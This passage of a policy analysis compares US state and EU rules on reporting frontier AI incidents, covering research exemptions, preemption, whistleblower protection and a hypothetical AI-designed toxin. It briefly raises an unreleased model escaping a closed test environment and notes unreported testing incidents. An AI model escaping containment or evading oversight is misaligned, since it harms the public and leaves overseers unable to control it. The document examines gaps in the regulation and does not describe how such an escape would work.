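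New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws would probably not have covered the testing incidents either. The shared definition makes the laws easier for companies to follow, but legislators in all three states would have to fix the gap separately.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* fines large developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no such exemption, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The difference matters very little today, because few if any university groups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. It could matter more if computing becomes much cheaper.

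Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes this as the only such legal requirement in the United States. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety-framework and transparency rules, and can see unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor might therefore find an incident that the company wrongly decided not to report, although that isn't the audit's main purpose.

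The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for leaving companies some freedom in how they manage risk, but a weaker one for a high reporting threshold, since regulators need to hear about smaller failures to know which rules to write. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate such evidence and think California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

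### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

No federal law appears to have displaced any of the three. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but Levy (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled and states were legislating anyway. In October, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell was still a proposal. Londono (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026) argues that any federal law should override state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

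The patchwork argument is currently fairly weak when applied to incident reporting, because the three states share a definition and differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. A company could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The argument will get stronger if California changes its definition and the others don't.

California and New York can let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter, and Illinois has a similar provision. Federal law can also override California's SB 53, and a weak federal law that did so could leave the public with fewer reports than it gets now.

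### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI in some medical devices. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition is much broader than California's, because harm to one person can be enough.

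The company that provides the high-risk system must generally report the incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the duty to report incidents will probably have little effect on these systems before those dates.

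Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce this reporting requirement since August 2026.

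A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI signed the code, which may help explain why, as GovAI notes, it notified EU authorities about Hugging Face although California required nothing. GovAI criticizes the EU system for requiring neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

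The Act has two broad exemptions for research. It doesn't apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

These exemptions make sense for most laboratories. A PhD student shouldn't need compliance staff to train a protein-folding model. But the second exemption is poorly suited to accidental escapes. If an unreleased model escapes a supposedly closed test environment and causes harm, the company could argue that the exemption still applies because it never planned a real-world test. Regulators could close this loophole by treating any test that affects outsiders as real-world testing, whatever the company intended.

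### Employees who report

SB 53 relies on companies to report themselves, so it also protects employees who speak up when a company doesn't. It bans frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Developers can't use a contract to take this right away.

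If the employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who would struggle to prove their managers' motives. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who reports.

The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on a safety team qualifies, but a salesperson who sees a worrying customer report probably does not. Contractors don't appear to qualify either, so staff at Irregular, the outside testing firm in several of the 2026 incidents, would have had no protection under these provisions.

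Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is a bit strong, because employees who aren't eligible can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But the general law helps only when there is a violation. An employee outside the safety team who reported an attack like the one on Hugging Face might have no violation to point to if the company had no duty to report the attack. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens protection for employees.

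Illinois's whistleblower rules use the same definition of a covered employee and also start in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety. EU whistleblower law applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers more people, including contractors, trainees and former staff as well as current employees.

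### One dangerous result, three organisations

Suppose an AI model designs a new protein toxin that, according to computer predictions, would be deadlier than ricin and have no treatment. Nobody has made it. Researchers get the same result at a US university with federal life sciences funding, at a small biotechnology company with no such funding, and at a large frontier developer whose own model produced the design during internal research.

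| Rules | University group | Small biotechnology company | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | No duty | No duty | No incident report; must follow its own safety framework and send summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
| US life sciences policy | Design work mostly exempt; full rules apply if the group proposes to make a toxin that meets the policy's definitions | No duty | No duty without federal funding |
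| EU AI Act, if the work is in the EU | Exempt if solely for research | Generally exempt before a product launch | Must assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is on the EU market; no incident report unless harm occurs |

The university group has to check the most rules, but it probably has nothing to report yet. If it applies for a federal grant to make the toxin, the proposal could need a full review, and the government could refuse to fund it. Until then, the group could email the design to collaborators or post it online without breaking any of the reporting rules in the table.

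The small company has even fewer obligations. Its position is much like that of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in 2021. It isn't a frontier developer, has no federal funding and has harmed nobody. It could make the toxin and still have no duty to report under these laws, though laws on biological weapons and dangerous materials might restrict what it did next. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and left those risks to later legislation. Lowering the computing threshold might not bring the company under the law, which covers only general-purpose models, because the company may be using a specialised biological one.

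The frontier developer has reporting duties, but they are slower and less direct than an incident report. If it assesses the result as a catastrophic risk from internal use, it must include a summary in its next submission to California, which could be three months away. If it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The summaries don't have to describe the toxin, and the developer can redact public documents for safety reasons. That's sensible, but officials may not realize from a vague summary that they need to act.

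Even a death might not trigger an incident report in California. If a customer used a design from the model to poison ten people, the harm would fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The developer also might not have lost control of the model, since it did what the customer asked. Under the EU's definition, a single death could require a report if the model contributed to it.
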